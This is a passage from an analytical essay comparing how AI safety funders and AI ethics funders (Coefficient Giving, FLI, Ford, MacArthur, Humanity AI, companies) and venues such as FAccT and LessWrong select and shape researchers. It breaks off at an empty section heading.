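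Open Philanthropy applied the idea to its own early grantmaking in a section of its *April 2017 Update on Grant to the Future of Life Institute* (2017) about which FLI projects it had been responsible for funding. Musk's donation would have paid for the strongest proposals anyway, so on this reasoning Open Philanthropy could take credit only for the projects his money would not have covered.

Such judgments are hard to check, even for very large grants, because they depend on what would have happened without the grant. Open Philanthropy gave $30 million to OpenAI. Campos and Schiff report that some in the field think the grant helped OpenAI speed up AI progress and so made the world less safe. Others reply that OpenAI would have raised the money elsewhere, and that the grant gave Open Philanthropy some influence over OpenAI's attention to safety.

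Coefficient Giving still applies the test to individuals. Its *Career development and transition funding* is for people who cannot otherwise find enough money, or whose existing money restricts what they can do. Staff may turn down promising applicants who have equivalent support elsewhere. The student would therefore be less likely to get a grant if she already had an unrestricted fellowship, but a fellowship that tied her to research on fairness might count in her favour.

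### What applicants have to show

In 2025 Open Philanthropy invited proposals for technical safety research and expected to spend about $40 million on them within five months. Its *Request for Proposals* lists 21 research areas, none of which concerns discrimination by deployed systems. Staff starred their favourite areas and advised applicants who were considering several areas to choose a starred one. They also said the list was "biased toward areas that our grant evaluators have familiarity with".

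Some of the areas looked open to boundary researchers. Researchers in both fields study jailbreaks, for example, which are inputs that make a model do what its developer tried to prevent. But Open Philanthropy was mainly interested in jailbreaks that lead AI agents to pursue a goal competently. Someone studying how users get a chatbot to produce racist abuse would have had to change her experiments as well as her wording. Applicants first submitted a 300-word expression of interest, and staff warned that they might later ask applicants to connect their proposals to two scenarios. In one, AI systems with about human ability develop goals that conflict with their developers' goals. In the other, today's methods fail to control systems far beyond human ability.

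Coefficient Giving drew a firmer boundary for work on governance. Its *Request for Proposals* on that subject, which closed in January 2026, excluded work without "likely major relevance to global catastrophic risks from AI". Ethics researchers also work on many of the topics it welcomed, such as outside audits of AI companies, legal liability and databases of AI incidents. An auditor who works on racial bias could therefore propose a study of audits, but she would need to show how it could help prevent a catastrophe.

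Reviewers began with three criteria: a theory of change (an account of how the project would make a catastrophe less likely or less severe), a track record or at least evidence of promise, and good strategic judgement. Coefficient's description of judgement includes being "scope sensitive", which means giving more weight to problems that affect more people. This could put off someone who thinks numbers should not outweigh an injustice to a small group, even if her project has a plausible link to catastrophe.

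Coefficient does not require applicants to share its outlook. It told governance applicants that familiarity with its perspective would probably help them, but that it expected many strong applicants to disagree substantially with most of its staff. Applicants for career funding write a proposal and a personal statement of up to 250 words each, and explain how their chosen career could help them reduce global catastrophic risk "or otherwise positively impact the long-term future". Staff particularly want people who have already engaged deeply with such questions. A student who thinks a catastrophe is unlikely could still satisfy them, but she would need to have spent time on the subject and to want a career in it.

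The Future of Life Institute (FLI) asks for a more specific commitment in its fellowships named after Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum. According to Oregon State University's *AI Existential Safety PhD Fellowship 2026*, the doctoral fellowships are for students who plan to work on AI existential safety, or who are already doing a doctorate and would not otherwise have money for such work. They pay tuition and fees for five years. FLI adds a $40,000 annual stipend at universities in the United States, Britain and Canada, and $10,000 for research expenses. Applicants for the postdoctoral version need a mentor who commits in writing to support their "AI existential safety research", according to Harvard University's *Future of Life Institute*.

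The written commitment therefore comes from the mentor. A professor of algorithmic fairness might gladly supervise the welfare-ranking study but hesitate to sign that commitment. FLI's wording is narrower than in 2015, when research only had to make AI more robust or beneficial. The two are not strictly comparable, though, because the earlier money funded projects and the fellowships fund people.

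Coefficient has also offered funding that a boundary researcher could seek without mentioning catastrophe. Arizona State University's *Funding Opportunity* (2026) describes a $10–30 million programme on how AI affects health and wellbeing, especially in poorer countries. The student might have had a case for funding if her welfare system had been in one of those countries. The programme is worth at most about 3% of what Coefficient expects to commit to AI safety this year.

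### Who changed direction

Funders in this field openly want researchers to change subject. Open Philanthropy encouraged technical researchers to apply even if they had "barely thought about" the topics on its list, and said that many researchers had recently switched to safety and done useful work there. In terms of sorting, this is an attempt at inducement, and the funder would count a switch as a success. It is harder to determine where the people who switch come from.

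Coefficient Giving describes four past recipients of its career grants, none of whom came from AI ethics. Alexandra Souly was a software engineer at Microsoft, Bryce Cai had co-founded a company that made biology software, Robi Rahman was moving out of chemical engineering and Cecil Abungu had specialised in constitutional law. Cai had concluded that AI safety was among the most pressing problems before he got the money. Souly had decided to change career after taking a course on the subject, and Rahman had also decided to change direction.

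In these cases, the grants mostly made a move easier for people who already wanted it. Cai estimates that his move would have taken several months longer without the money. Abungu, who received two grants, says that without them he would probably have had to do other work to pay for his doctorate. The funder chose these four success stories, so they can't show what happened to other recipients or to rejected applicants. They suggest that some of the field's growth comes from people from engineering, science and law, which would make it less likely that safety grants mainly take people away from research on discrimination.

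The career grants are also a small part of the total. Good Ventures' *Support for Career Development and Transitions* puts them at $7,486,651 from 2022 to mid-2025. If grants have changed what established researchers work on, project grants and support for whole organisations are more likely causes.

### Whether one funder narrows the field

Campos and Schiff write that it is hard to overstate how much Open Philanthropy's money mattered, and that it let the organisation express "its strategic preferences and ideology through numerous channels". They also report other scholars' criticism that AI safety is a "near-monoculture". Critics argue that a funder can shape a field without forcing anyone to change their views. In their account, when one funder pays for most of a field, researchers learn what it likes, and those who fit get the salaries that let them train the next generation. Projects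 outside its interests end for lack of money, even if nobody has found fault with them.

Coefficient's changing methods make part of this more plausible. *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, a 2026 post by a member of its staff, explains that it funds renewals for existing grantees and outside proposals, "often with some creative steering and reshaping by the investigator". Increasingly, it also decides which organisations the field lacks and finds people to found them. It closed its governance programme to make time for this, which left boundary researchers with one fewer way to get their own ideas funded.

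Berger warns about the same danger in his letter, where he says he wants to avoid acting like funders who think they have all the answers and treat grantees "almost like subcontractors". He thinks funding any project above a certain level of cost-effectiveness, whatever its strategy, helps a funder stay open to what grantees know. He also wants staff to take responsibility for whole problems and to find founders for missing organisations, and acknowledges that these aims are in tension.

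Coefficient's staff have answered the charge of narrowness partly by saying that they support people who criticise them, and that staff and grantees criticise AI companies in public. Criticism of AI companies is the weaker evidence, because someone can think that OpenAI is reckless and still agree entirely with Coefficient about which risks matter. A grant to someone who thinks that catastrophic risk gets too much attention would be better evidence. The governance programme's exclusion would still have allowed a grant to such a person, but not for most of the work she would want to do. Some critics of effective altruism have also said that they feared losing grants.

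Another reply is that there is no single house view. Coefficient Giving told applicants that its staff disagree on many points, and its grants have gone to people with very different ideas about how to make AI safe. Campos and Schiff describe deep disagreements within the field over whether to pause AI development and whether working with AI companies helps. These disagreements are about how to prevent a catastrophe. The funding criteria leave less room for disagreement about whether preventing catastrophe should be the aim, which is the more important question for a boundary researcher.

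The number of donors is also a poor guide to the range of opinion among them. Applicants for governance grants could let Coefficient share their materials with more than 20 other philanthropists who wanted to hear about grants it recommended. This gives a good proposal more chances of being funded, but one set of reviewers may decide which proposals many of those donors hear about.

The last reply is that Coefficient is short of staff, not of money or goodwill. Coefficient Giving says staff time is the main limit on its impact. According to *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, a new grantmaker would probably direct over $30 million in grants in the first year, three times Musk's donation to FLI, and without that hire the money usually sits unused for another year. A commenter was unconvinced and named five organisations that could each use another $10 million. The author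 replied that some groups prefer money from other sources because it is scarcer, that others could use more money but not as well as the best alternatives could, and that staff have no time to keep reinvestigating every grantee.

If this is right, a rejection or a long silence is weak evidence of what Coefficient thinks of a researcher's field. But a shortage of staff would tend to narrow the range of work that gets funded. A grantmaker with little time will find it easier to renew a grant to a group she knows than to assess a sociologist who uses unfamiliar methods. Coefficient has also sped up its decisions, so that a typical grant now needs active approval from only one person besides its investigator. The staffing post named four grantmakers whom the team had hired soon after university, and another commenter pointed out that all four had been to Harvard or Oxford. This makes the judgement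 of a few people with similar backgrounds more important, though it doesn't show that Coefficient has turned down good boundary work.

### Evidence that would show inducement

The best evidence is probably already in Coefficient's files. In the 2025 technical programme, some applicants received a "revise and resubmit" response to their first expression of interest. Comparing the two versions with each other and with the applicants' earlier papers would show whether they had changed only their wording or their experiments too. What grantees later published would show whether the change lasted.

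Published papers could provide a broader test. Open Philanthropy announced its starred topics on a known date, and its spending on technical safety rose from $46 million in 2024 to $157 million in 2025. If researchers began working on the starred topics for the first time at a faster rate than on similar unstarred ones, that would suggest the funding drew them in. Staff probably starred topics that were already becoming popular, though, so the comparison would need to account for earlier trends.

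The collapse of the FTX Future Fund is a flawed natural experiment. Its grantees lost money for reasons unrelated to their research, so if the money had induced them to work on safety, some should have returned to their earlier subjects. But OpenAI released ChatGPT in the same month, and interest in AI safety rose sharply. Grantees who stayed may have done so because of ChatGPT, or because another funder replaced the money.

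Public grant records are not enough to measure the effect of grants. The compiler of the funder bulletin counted 226 public grants by Coefficient in 2025 but did not know how much it had given through unpublished grants. The records also omit rejected applicants, and without data on them nobody can tell whether the people who got grants changed more than those who did not. Coefficient already asks governance applicants whether it may show their materials to other funders. It could also ask to share them with researchers who want to study the effect of its grants.

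## Grants from civil-rights foundations, governments and companies

Several of the foundations that fund AI ethics work were making grants decades before the field existed. The Ford Foundation has a $16 billion endowment and has funded work against poverty and injustice for 90 years. Such foundations mostly took up AI as a new source of problems they already worked on, such as discrimination in hiring, policing and housing. They consider whom a system affects and whether a project would give those people more power over it, while safety funders consider how a project would make a catastrophe less likely.

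### How the foundations choose

When the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR) opened in December 2021, four foundation leaders explained why they supported it. The computer scientist Timnit Gebru founded DAIR a year after her dismissal from Google, to do AI research independently of large technology companies. In DAIR's *Timnit Gebru Launches Independent AI Research Institute* (2021), Darren Walker of the Ford Foundation said that technology should challenge inequality and that the people it affects should have priority. John Palfrey of the MacArthur Foundation wanted research free of corporate constraints and led by people whom the AI field had excluded. Allison Scott of the Kapor Center wanted research that would drive advocacy, and Mark Malloch-Brown of the Open Society Foundations wanted accountability and fairness from the start of AI projects.

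These quotations come from a press release about an institute the four had already chosen, so they are weak evidence of how foundation staff compare proposals. But each of the four talked about who would do the research, who would benefit or what it would lead to. None argued that the subject was neglected or named a technical result DAIR should aim for.

Katy Knight, who runs the Siegel Family Endowment, was more explicit in the foundation's *Who Controls AI?*, calling AI's future a democratic challenge and not "a technical problem to be solved by engineers". The foundation added that it was funding organisations that shift the balance of power, not "thought pieces". This is also a theory of change, but the change is in who makes decisions. An applicant can satisfy it without any view on how capable AI will become.

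The Ford Foundation accepts no unsolicited proposals, according to Granted AI, a grants database that reproduces the foundation's notice. Its staff therefore have to know of an organisation already, or find it. The foundation's *Awarded grants* gives a total of 1,797 grants worth $715 million in 2022, and the median grant was $250,000.

Many of the grants also let recipients decide how to spend the money. MacArthur describes its grants to DAIR and similar groups as flexible support, and Ford often calls its own core support. Such grants are more likely to select researchers than to induce them to change their work, because a funder that lets an organisation choose its own projects has little reason to ask anyone to reword a proposal. A researcher would first encounter the funder's preferences when she applied for a job at the organisation. Coefficient's list of 21 research areas, by contrast,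 lets her see what the funder wants before she writes anything.

Foundations also fund work other than research. The Algorithmic Justice League, founded by the computer scientist Joy Buolamwini, tells stories and makes art about AI's effects, runs a tool for reporting harms, and campaigns for new rules in government and industry, according to MacArthur Foundation's *Code for Science and Society*. The same source lists $300,000 for REAL ML, which runs workshops to turn studies of algorithmic accountability into practical interventions. According to MacArthur Foundation's *AI for the People*, the foundation gave $570,000 from 2020 to 2023 to a communications firm that uses popular culture to explain how technology harms Black people.

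Technical research does get funded if somebody can use it to support an argument. DAIR aims to give marginalised groups data they can use to press for change. Tech Brew's *Timnit Gebru debuts DAIR* (2021) gives the example of an AI analysis of aerial images of a region where many poor people live. The analysis suggested that developers had turned most of the vacant land there into housing for wealthy people between 2011 and 2017.

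### The founding money of three organisations

The Ford Foundation approved a $1 million grant to DAIR in October 2021 for research "by and for the benefit of marginalized communities", and the MacArthur Foundation gave another $1 million that year. Together, these grants made up more than half of the $3.7 million in funding that Tech Brew reported at DAIR's launch. The Rockefeller Foundation contributed nearly $200,000, according to Granted AI's copy of the foundation's announcement.

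The same two foundations continued their funding, with Ford giving $1.1 million in 2023 and, according to the Ford Foundation's *General Support*, another $1.25 million in April 2025. MacArthur gave $450,000 in 2023 and, according to the MacArthur Foundation's *The Distributed Artificial Intelligence Research Institute*, $800,000 in 2025. These grants brought the two foundations' total to $5.6 million in about four years.

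DAIR is a fairly clear case of selection, because its founding donors were paying Gebru to continue work she had already chosen. DAIR reported that these donors had long supported people in the field, including her. Some of the money was also available for reasons unrelated to AI. Ford funded its 2021 grant with money it had borrowed from investors through a social bond in response to Covid-19.

The Algorithmic Justice League grew more slowly. The Ford Foundation gave it $121,330 in April 2020 for research and "creative science communication projects", then approved $570,000 in May 2021, $1.33 million in August 2023 and $710,144 in October 2025. In 2023, MacArthur contributed $250,000 and the Heising-Simons Foundation $400,000. Ford's four grants make up about four-fifths of the $3.4 million total, so a single funder can dominate one organisation in this stream even though none dominates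 the stream as a whole.

AI Now, the New York institute where Raji and Dobbe wrote their reply to the 2016 safety agenda, opened with a broader subject, the social implications of AI. Luminate's *The AI Now Institute* records a grant of $1.5 million over 44 months from 2017. Luminate is one of eBay founder Pierre Omidyar's philanthropic organisations. In October 2017 the Ford Foundation gave $250,000 to create a post at AI Now guiding research on civil rights, and in 2019 it gave the same amount for policy research on rights and liberties.

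Of these grants, the one Ford made to create a post at AI Now is the most likely to have led its recipient into work it would not otherwise have done. Ford has a civil-rights mission, and it paid an institute with a wider remit to hire someone for civil-rights work. But the institute probably wanted to do this work anyway. NYU's *New Artificial Intelligence Research Institute Launches* reports that AI Now opened in partnership with the American Civil Liberties Union, which was to help it understand the communities that AI affects most. Only the institute's plans from before it spoke to Ford could show whether the grant changed its work.

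In a Guardian article quoted by Tech Brew, Gebru wrote that speaking up against a possible funder would put her colleagues' jobs at risk as well as her own. Some critics of effective altruism have voiced the same fear about safety grants. DAIR planned to protect itself by earning more from consulting on AI ethics. But consulting clients can leave too, and they are likely to include companies that use AI.

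### Humanity AI

In October 2025 ten foundations began to coordinate their AI grants and announced Humanity AI, which they said would spend $500 million over five years. According to the Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Foundations commit $500 million to curb AI developers' influence* (2025), the initiative aims to reduce wealthy AI developers' influence over how the technology evolves. The founding members are the Ford, MacArthur, Kapor, Mozilla, Mellon, Lumina, Doris Duke and Packard foundations, the Omidyar Network and the Siegel Family Endowment.

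Members grant some of the $500 million on their own, with advice from the group, and some together, according to Fast Company Middle East's *Big Philanthropy teams up to take on Big AI*. Rockefeller Philanthropy Advisors, a non-profit that manages projects for donors, runs the shared pool, according to MacArthur Foundation's *Humanity AI commits $500 million to build a people-centered future for AI*. Each member promised grants in at least one of five areas: democracy, education, humanities and culture, labour and the economy, and security. The members described these as new investments, but some of the money may still go to groups they would have supported anyway, and the total does not show how much.

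The MacArthur Foundation announced the first $10 million of its own aligned grants in *$10 million to advance AI by and for people*. AI Now, the Brookings Institution and the London School of Economics received $2 million each. New America, the Pulitzer Center and the Washington Center for Equitable Growth received $1 million each, and the research institute Data & Society and the Human Rights Data Analysis Group received $500,000 each. AI Now's grant was for work on national security and AI, and New America's was for international dialogue on AI and geopolitics. Safety funders also pay for work on both subjects.

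The pool made its first grants in May 2026. Ford Foundation's *Humanity AI Announces More Than $18 Million in New Grants* lists ten organisations that received $500,000 each, including DAIR, AI Now, the Center for Democracy and Technology, the Council on Foreign Relations and Partnership on AI. Another $3 million went to AI Civics, a Data & Society project that will bring people together in public libraries to discuss how communities can influence AI. These grants total $8 million, and the other $10 million in the headline was for an open call that had not yet begun. At least five of the eleven recipients also had separate grants from MacArthur, so these funders, like safety funders, return to groups they know.

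MacArthur's aligned grants, the pooled grants and the open call add up to $28 million, or less than 6% of the amount promised. Other members have presumably made aligned grants too, which would make the real share higher.

The coalition sets out what applicants have to show most clearly in its open call, which Humanity AI (2026) announced on 10 September 2026 with a deadline of 21 October. The call covers three of the five areas, leaving out democracy and security. Grants range from $75,000 to $1 million over up to three years, so the $10 million could fund between 10 and 133 projects. The money is only for work in the United States, and the lead applicant must be a tax-exempt non-profit or have one as a sponsor.

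Humanity AI's *Open Call for Proposals* (2026) requires projects to be community-led, meaning that the people most affected by the technology define the goals, shape the approach and drive the work. Consulting them is not enough. The coalition also excludes projects that are "primarily about research without advancing community leadership and action". Within those limits, it will fund campaigns to regulate AI at work or in schools, resistance to systems that communities do not want, and technical work, including evaluations, audits and datasets.

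### Whether technical safety work qualifies

Of Humanity AI's five areas, security sounds closest to safety research. MacArthur explains it with examples of deployed systems, from driverless cars to automated lending decisions. Research on the Uber crash in Tempe would fit, and so might research on how a car's vision system handles conditions unlike those it was trained on. A study of whether future models might hide their goals from their developers would fit less easily. None of the grants that MacArthur or Humanity AI has described so far pays for technical research on keeping advanced systems under control.

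The open call has room for a little safety research, provided that a community leads it. The coalition invites "audit approaches that ensure AI systems work as intended", which is close to what safety researchers mean by catching a misspecified objective. It also gives priority to open-weight models, whose internal parameters anyone can download and which outside researchers need if they want to trace how a model works internally. But most technical safety work would fail the requirement for community leadership, because a study of models that hide misbehaviour in tests, for example, has no obvious community to define its goals.

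In *Closing the Gap*, the blogger bradleclerc argues that no one funds work between the two fields. His example is a researcher who uses interpretability methods to study how a language model encodes racial bias. He says Open Philanthropy's reviewers would see a proposal about justice that fit none of their 21 research areas, while Humanity AI's reviewers would not understand the mathematics. The researcher would therefore have to win a safety grant and slip in the fairness work, or win an ethics grant and play down the method.

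His example is plausible, but he cites no rejected proposal or interview to support it. He also wrote that none of Humanity AI's areas mentions evaluation, but the open call now lists evaluations and audits among the work it will fund. MacArthur has funded the Human Rights Data Analysis Group to build AI infrastructure for civil society, so the foundation does support technical work. The exclusion of projects that are mainly research is a more likely obstacle for his researcher. It would also rule out a sociologist's purely academic study of discrimination, so it isn't specific to technical work.

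The doctoral student with the welfare-ranking system would face the same obstacles with either version of her paper. She would first have to move the study to an American city, find a non-profit to sponsor her, and persuade the coalition that welfare belongs under labour and the economy. Then she might join a claimants' organisation that decided which parts of the system to examine, help it audit the rankings, and use the results to campaign for a right of appeal. Whether the claimants were in charge would matter much more than whether she called the problem unfair treatment or a misspecified objective.

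Humanity AI is therefore only a partial ethics counterpart to Coefficient's research programmes, because its open call will mostly pay organisations to act, while Coefficient will pay researchers to publish papers. University researchers who study discrimination may get little from it, and the money could draw some of them towards advocacy groups rather than other kinds of research.

### Company money

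Technology companies paid for AI ethics work from early on. Google and Facebook Research helped fund the first FAT* conference. AI Now formerly took money from Microsoft Research and DeepMind, according to InfluenceWatch, a conservative website that tracks non-profits and their donors. Meredith Whittaker, who co-founded AI Now, was leading a research group at Google when the institute opened.

The AI Now Institute says it has been independent since mid-2022 and no longer accepts corporate funding. InfluenceWatch quotes a narrower rule, covering companies "whose practices and products our work is dedicated to examining".

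The welfare example shows what such a rule can prevent. Suppose the contractor that built the ranking system offers to pay for the student's study. She might soften her conclusions to win a second grant, which would be inducement. If she stayed critical, colleagues might still discount her work because the contractor paid for it, which would be labelling. Refusing the money avoids both problems, but the contractor can then offer it to someone whose earlier papers were gentler. If the sharpest critics all refuse, the researchers whom companies fund will be milder as a group, even if no company has influenced any of them.

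A ban on corporate donors does not cover people who made their money from companies. Humanity AI's members include foundations built on the fortunes of eBay founder Omidyar, Hewlett-Packard co-founder David Packard and Mitch Kapor, who founded the software company Lotus. This complicates bradleclerc's contrast between "tech wealth on one side, progressive philanthropy on the other". The safety field has had a more direct version of the same problem. Campos and Schiff report that Eliezer Yudkowsky introduced DeepMind's founders to Peter Thiel, then the lead donor to Yudkowsky's institute, and that Thiel became DeepMind's first investor. Thiel gave to the institute as an individual, so a ban on corporate donors would not have applied to him.

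The wealthiest AI companies now also give money to the kind of groups that Humanity AI wants to support. OpenAI's *Supporting nonprofit and community innovation* (2025) announced that applications to its $50 million fund for community organisations would open that September. The rules in OpenAI's *People-First AI Fund* (2025) excluded centres inside larger institutions and projects that rely on another organisation's legal status. AI Now could not have applied while it was part of New York University, nor could the Algorithmic Justice League when it was a project of Code for Science and Society. The rules were general, so they don't show that OpenAI meant to exclude its critics. Because they also ruled out university research centres, the fund offers boundary researchers very little.

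Company money can also reach research on the divide itself. Atoosa Kasirzadeh, who compared the ethics and safety literatures with Bálint Gyevnár, lists both Google DeepMind and Carnegie Mellon University as affiliations. Companies and universities both employ researchers who work across the two fields, and a rule on institutional donations does not determine whether they are independent.

### Funders of both kinds of work

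A funder that pays for both ethics and safety research could weaken sorting, because researchers would not have to choose a community before applying. DeepMind, for example, has given money to AI Now and employs its own safety researchers. But its support for AI Now ended, and under the institute's current rule, AI Now would refuse any more.

Coefficient Giving is another partial example. According to fundsforNGOs' *RFPs* (2026), its programme on health and wellbeing in a world that AI may transform funds implementation, policy, new institutions and infrastructure as well as research, with grants from under $100,000 to $10 million. Humanity AI supports similar work, but Coefficient has not made community leadership the defining condition. Although small, the programme is worth at least as much as Humanity AI's entire open call.

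Ethics and safety funders overlap partly in governance. MacArthur's first aligned grants included $2 million to AI Now for work on national security and $1 million to New America for work on geopolitics, together 30% of the total. A safety funder might have supported similar projects if the applicants had linked them to a catastrophe. Researchers who study how governments buy or regulate AI therefore have a better chance of satisfying both kinds of funder than those who study how models work internally.

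Government agencies have less reason than either group of foundations to favour one community, because they pay for research in many fields. bradleclerc points out that American federal money spans ethics and safety "without clean categorization". Campos and Schiff write that government agencies and many private foundations increasingly want applicants to provide evaluation plans, cost–benefit analyses or randomised trials. The student could meet such a requirement under either label by proposing to measure whether families with equal needs receive equal help before and after the city changes what its system predicts.

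Public money may be less neutral than this suggests. Gebru wrote in the same Guardian article that the leaders of big technology companies also control the government's agenda for AI research, though the passage Tech Brew quotes includes no evidence for this claim. An agency could test its own reviewers by sending the same study to two similar panels, once as research on discrimination and once as research on misspecified objectives. If the scores differed, the agency would be selecting by label, even if its programmes were open to everyone.

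### The two philanthropic streams

Humanity AI will spread its $500 million over five years, an average of $100 million a year. In *Closing the Gap*, bradleclerc misleadingly compares the full sum with one year of Open Philanthropy's spending on AI safety, calling it about four times as large. Coefficient expects to commit at least ten times Humanity AI's yearly average to AI safety in 2026. Humanity AI's money also has to cover schools, workplaces and the arts. Its members have not published their individual shares, so outsiders cannot tell whether one or two of them provide most of the money.

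| | Catastrophic-risk funders | Public-interest foundations |
|---|---|---|
| Size | Coefficient committed $351 million in 2025 and expects to commit over $1 billion in 2026 | Humanity AI promises $500 million over five years, about $100 million a year |
| Concentration | Coefficient gave nearly three-quarters of philanthropic funding in 2025, and will probably give a little over half in 2026 | Ten founding members with unpublished shares; Ford and MacArthur often fund the same groups |
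| How applicants get in | Open calls with lists of topics, renewals, and new organisations that staff help to found | Ford's staff find grantees themselves; Humanity AI has one open call |
| What applicants must show | A way to make a catastrophe less likely or less severe, evidence of ability, and good strategic judgement | Leadership by the people AI affects, and a way to give them more power over it |
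| Eligible outputs | Technical and governance research, training, career changes and new organisations | Advocacy, audits, evaluations, datasets, journalism, art and policy research; the open call excludes projects that are mainly research |

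## Conferences, workshops and forums

Where research appears affects who reads and judges it and what evidence they want. Once the doctoral student who studies the welfare-ranking system finishes her analysis, for example, she could submit it to an ethics conference, post it on a safety forum, or send it to a general AI conference with a track on alignment, the work of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend.

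### Review at FAccT and AIES

FAccT has received more submissions and accepted a larger share of them each year since 2024. It accepted 24.1% of 725 submissions in 2024 and 26.8% of 812 in 2025 (FAccT, 2025). For the June 2026 meeting in Montreal, it accepted 325 of 985 submissions, or 33% (FAccT, 2026).

At ACM FAccT, three reviewers read each paper without knowing who wrote it, and an area chair, who oversees them, recommends a decision. In 2026 there were 640 reviewers and 126 area chairs. The organisers matched them to papers using the subject areas that authors had chosen and the reviewers' publications and stated preferences. For 2027, FAccT requires all authors to sign up as possible reviewers, and wants people with reviewing experience, at FAccT or in their own discipline. A safety researcher who has reviewed for a machine-learning conference would qualify. Because authors must sign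 up, FAccT can ask more safety researchers to review if more of them submit papers.

Authors waited 92 days for a final decision in 2026, from 13 January to 15 April. The chairs thought this was too rushed for reviewers, and the 2027 schedule allows 140 days. The AAAI Conference on AI, Ethics, and Society (AIES) is faster. For its October 2026 meeting, it set a deadline of 21 May and promised decisions eight weeks later, on 16 July (AIES, *9th AAAI Conference on AI, Ethics, and Society*, 2026). AIES began in 2018 as a small gathering beside the main AAAI conference, with 57 papers, when AI ethics was "something of a niche topic" (AIES, 2025).

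The 2026 FAccT was the first to let authors revise a paper and have the reviewers read it again. FAccT (2025) explained that some promising papers had failed because their authors had no proper chance to respond, and that written rebuttals often do little to change reviewers' minds. Highly interdisciplinary papers had also caused miscommunication. The chairs accepted 109 papers outright and asked for revisions to another 304, of which they eventually accepted 216. Two-thirds of the accepted papers had therefore been revised on request.

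If the student interviews claimants only because a reviewer asked her to and she wants the paper accepted, that is inducement on a small scale. FAccT's records should contain drafts of most of these papers from before and after the reviewers' written requests for changes. Comparing the drafts would show how often reviewers steer authors towards the conference's usual methods and vocabulary, and how often they only want clearer statistics. The chairs noticed that some authors made every change reviewers requested and ended up with a worse paper.

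### What FAccT counts as a contribution

FAccT sorts papers into six focus areas. In 2026, 115 of the accepted papers were mainly about evaluations, which include audits of a system for fairness or safety. Another 78 were mainly about people's experiences of computer systems, 40 about power relations, 32 about developing or deploying a system, 30 about law and policy, and 30 about normative questions. The student could submit either version of her paper as an evaluation.

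It is less certain that both versions would be in scope. ACM FAccT excluded work on purely hypothetical concerns and work without "deep engagement with the social components of computational systems". The paper on a misspecified objective addresses a real concern, because the city already uses the system. But it might not engage deeply enough with the social components if the student reported only how the error changes as the model improves, and not how caseworkers use the scores or what happens to families at the bottom of the list.

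The exclusion of hypothetical concerns still allows some research on future systems. The organisers invite foresight studies of new technologies and research on people's needs and perceptions of "envisioned" systems. Their topics include interpretability, value alignment and red teaming, in which testers attack a system to find its weaknesses. A paper on whether future models might deceive their developers could therefore be in scope if it also examined, say, how regulators would detect the deception. The decision would depend largely on what the reviewer considered purely hypothetical. FAccT's 2025 call had a nearly identical exclusion, and the 2026 organisers kept it but added that they welcome varied methods and disciplines.

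ACM FAccT accepts some contributions that a machine-learning conference would not. Its CRAFT track is for people such as journalists, organisers and artists, and FAccT puts critique, reflection and power "at its core". The student could use the track to present her findings with an organisation of welfare claimants.

People affiliated with FAccT have disagreed about what the conference should reward. *Four Years of FAccT* (2022) classifies their criticisms and suggestions. Some wanted more recognition for non-technical approaches and others for mathematical models, so even within the ethics community, a paper that combines methods may disappoint both groups. People also asked for clearer standards for interdisciplinary work, and complained of insularity and an echo chamber.

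### Sponsors of the ethics conferences

FAccT prominently refused a company's money in 2021, when it suspended Google's sponsorship. Timnit Gebru, a co-founder of FAccT, had left Google in December 2020 in a dispute over a paper she had co-written on the dangers of large language models. She says Google fired her, but Google says she resigned. In February 2021 Google fired Margaret Mitchell, who had led its ethical AI team with Gebru and was one of the chairs of FAccT's 2021 programme, and accused her of taking confidential documents. A little over a week later, VentureBeat's *AI ethics research conference suspends Google sponsorship* reported that FAccT's executive committee had decided sponsorship by Google that year would not be in the community's best interests.

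The conference's break with Google was limited, as DeepMind, which has the same parent company, also sponsored it. Michael Ekstrand, who helped manage sponsorship, said in Times Higher Education's *Conference suspends Google sponsorship after ethics experts exit* that Google would be "on equal footing" with any other organisation the next year. Google researchers have since held senior positions at the conference, including programme chair for 2026 and 2027.

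By 2023 FAccT had a written procedure for deciding who could sponsor it. Its *Statement Regarding Sponsorship and Financial Support* sets out five sponsorship levels, from $10,000 to $75,000. Steering committee members had at least a week to object to a proposed sponsor, with evidence. Two objections led to a vote, and the sponsor was accepted unless a majority voted against it. Sponsors paid into a general fund and had no say over papers, speakers or reviewers.

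Large AI companies still sponsor AI ethics conferences despite these rules. ACM's *World's Leading AI Ethics Experts Gather in Athens* (2025) thanks Amazon, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Sony and TikTok, among others, for supporting FAccT 2025. AIES took money from Google DeepMind, Google, Salesforce, Sony AI, IBM, eBay and JPMorgan Chase in 2024, according to ACM SIGAI's *Conference Reports*. OpenAI and Google DeepMind also employ many safety researchers, so corporate sponsorship probably does little to push researchers towards one community, but it could influence what both publish about the companies.

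Companies have more direct influence over their own employees' papers. Gebru says Google tried to make her retract her paper or remove her name, and Reuters reported that another Google researcher had complained of "deeply insidious" edits by company lawyers. A former OpenAI employee gave a similar account in Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity*. He said policy, communications and legal staff searched research papers for unflattering implications, and that this affected which projects people were willing to start. Ethics and safety researchers in companies therefore share a problem that anonymous conference review cannot solve, because reviewers never see the papers that employers stop.

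### LessWrong and the Alignment Forum

LessWrong is an online forum where people interested in improving their reasoning discuss many subjects, and it is a main meeting place for alignment researchers. Authors do not need an academic job or approval from anonymous reviewers to post there. Readers comment under each post and vote it up or down, which affects how many people see it. The student could post her result on the day she finishes it and respond to objections that week.

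Forum votes and comments serve some of the purposes of peer review. FAccT assigns each paper three reviewers, who must explain their judgement and do not know the author's name. On a forum, people choose what to read, can see who wrote it and can vote without giving a reason. A well-known author will probably get more readers, and so more criticism, than a newcomer. A vote also doesn't show whether the reader checked the analysis or just found the subject interesting.

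The Alignment Forum is a smaller, more selective offshoot of LessWrong. According to Transformer, a researcher must gain "significant trust" from existing members to join, for example by posting a lot of good alignment writing to LessWrong. Working on alignment professionally is not enough. A researcher with three FAccT papers and a job testing models for safety would still be expected to earn members' trust. The requirement favors people who already know the community and gives everyone else a reason to write for LessWrong.

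Posting on LessWrong can affect a researcher's reputation elsewhere. The forum has also hosted posts about transhumanism and what Transformer calls techno-eugenics. David Krueger, an AI professor at the University of Montreal, wrote on the forum that unsupported claims there lead some established academics to think its users know little and are very sure of themselves. A fairness researcher who finds the student's post might assume the student shares other users' views. That would be labelling, since she might have posted only for the quick comments.

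### Alignment tracks and prizes

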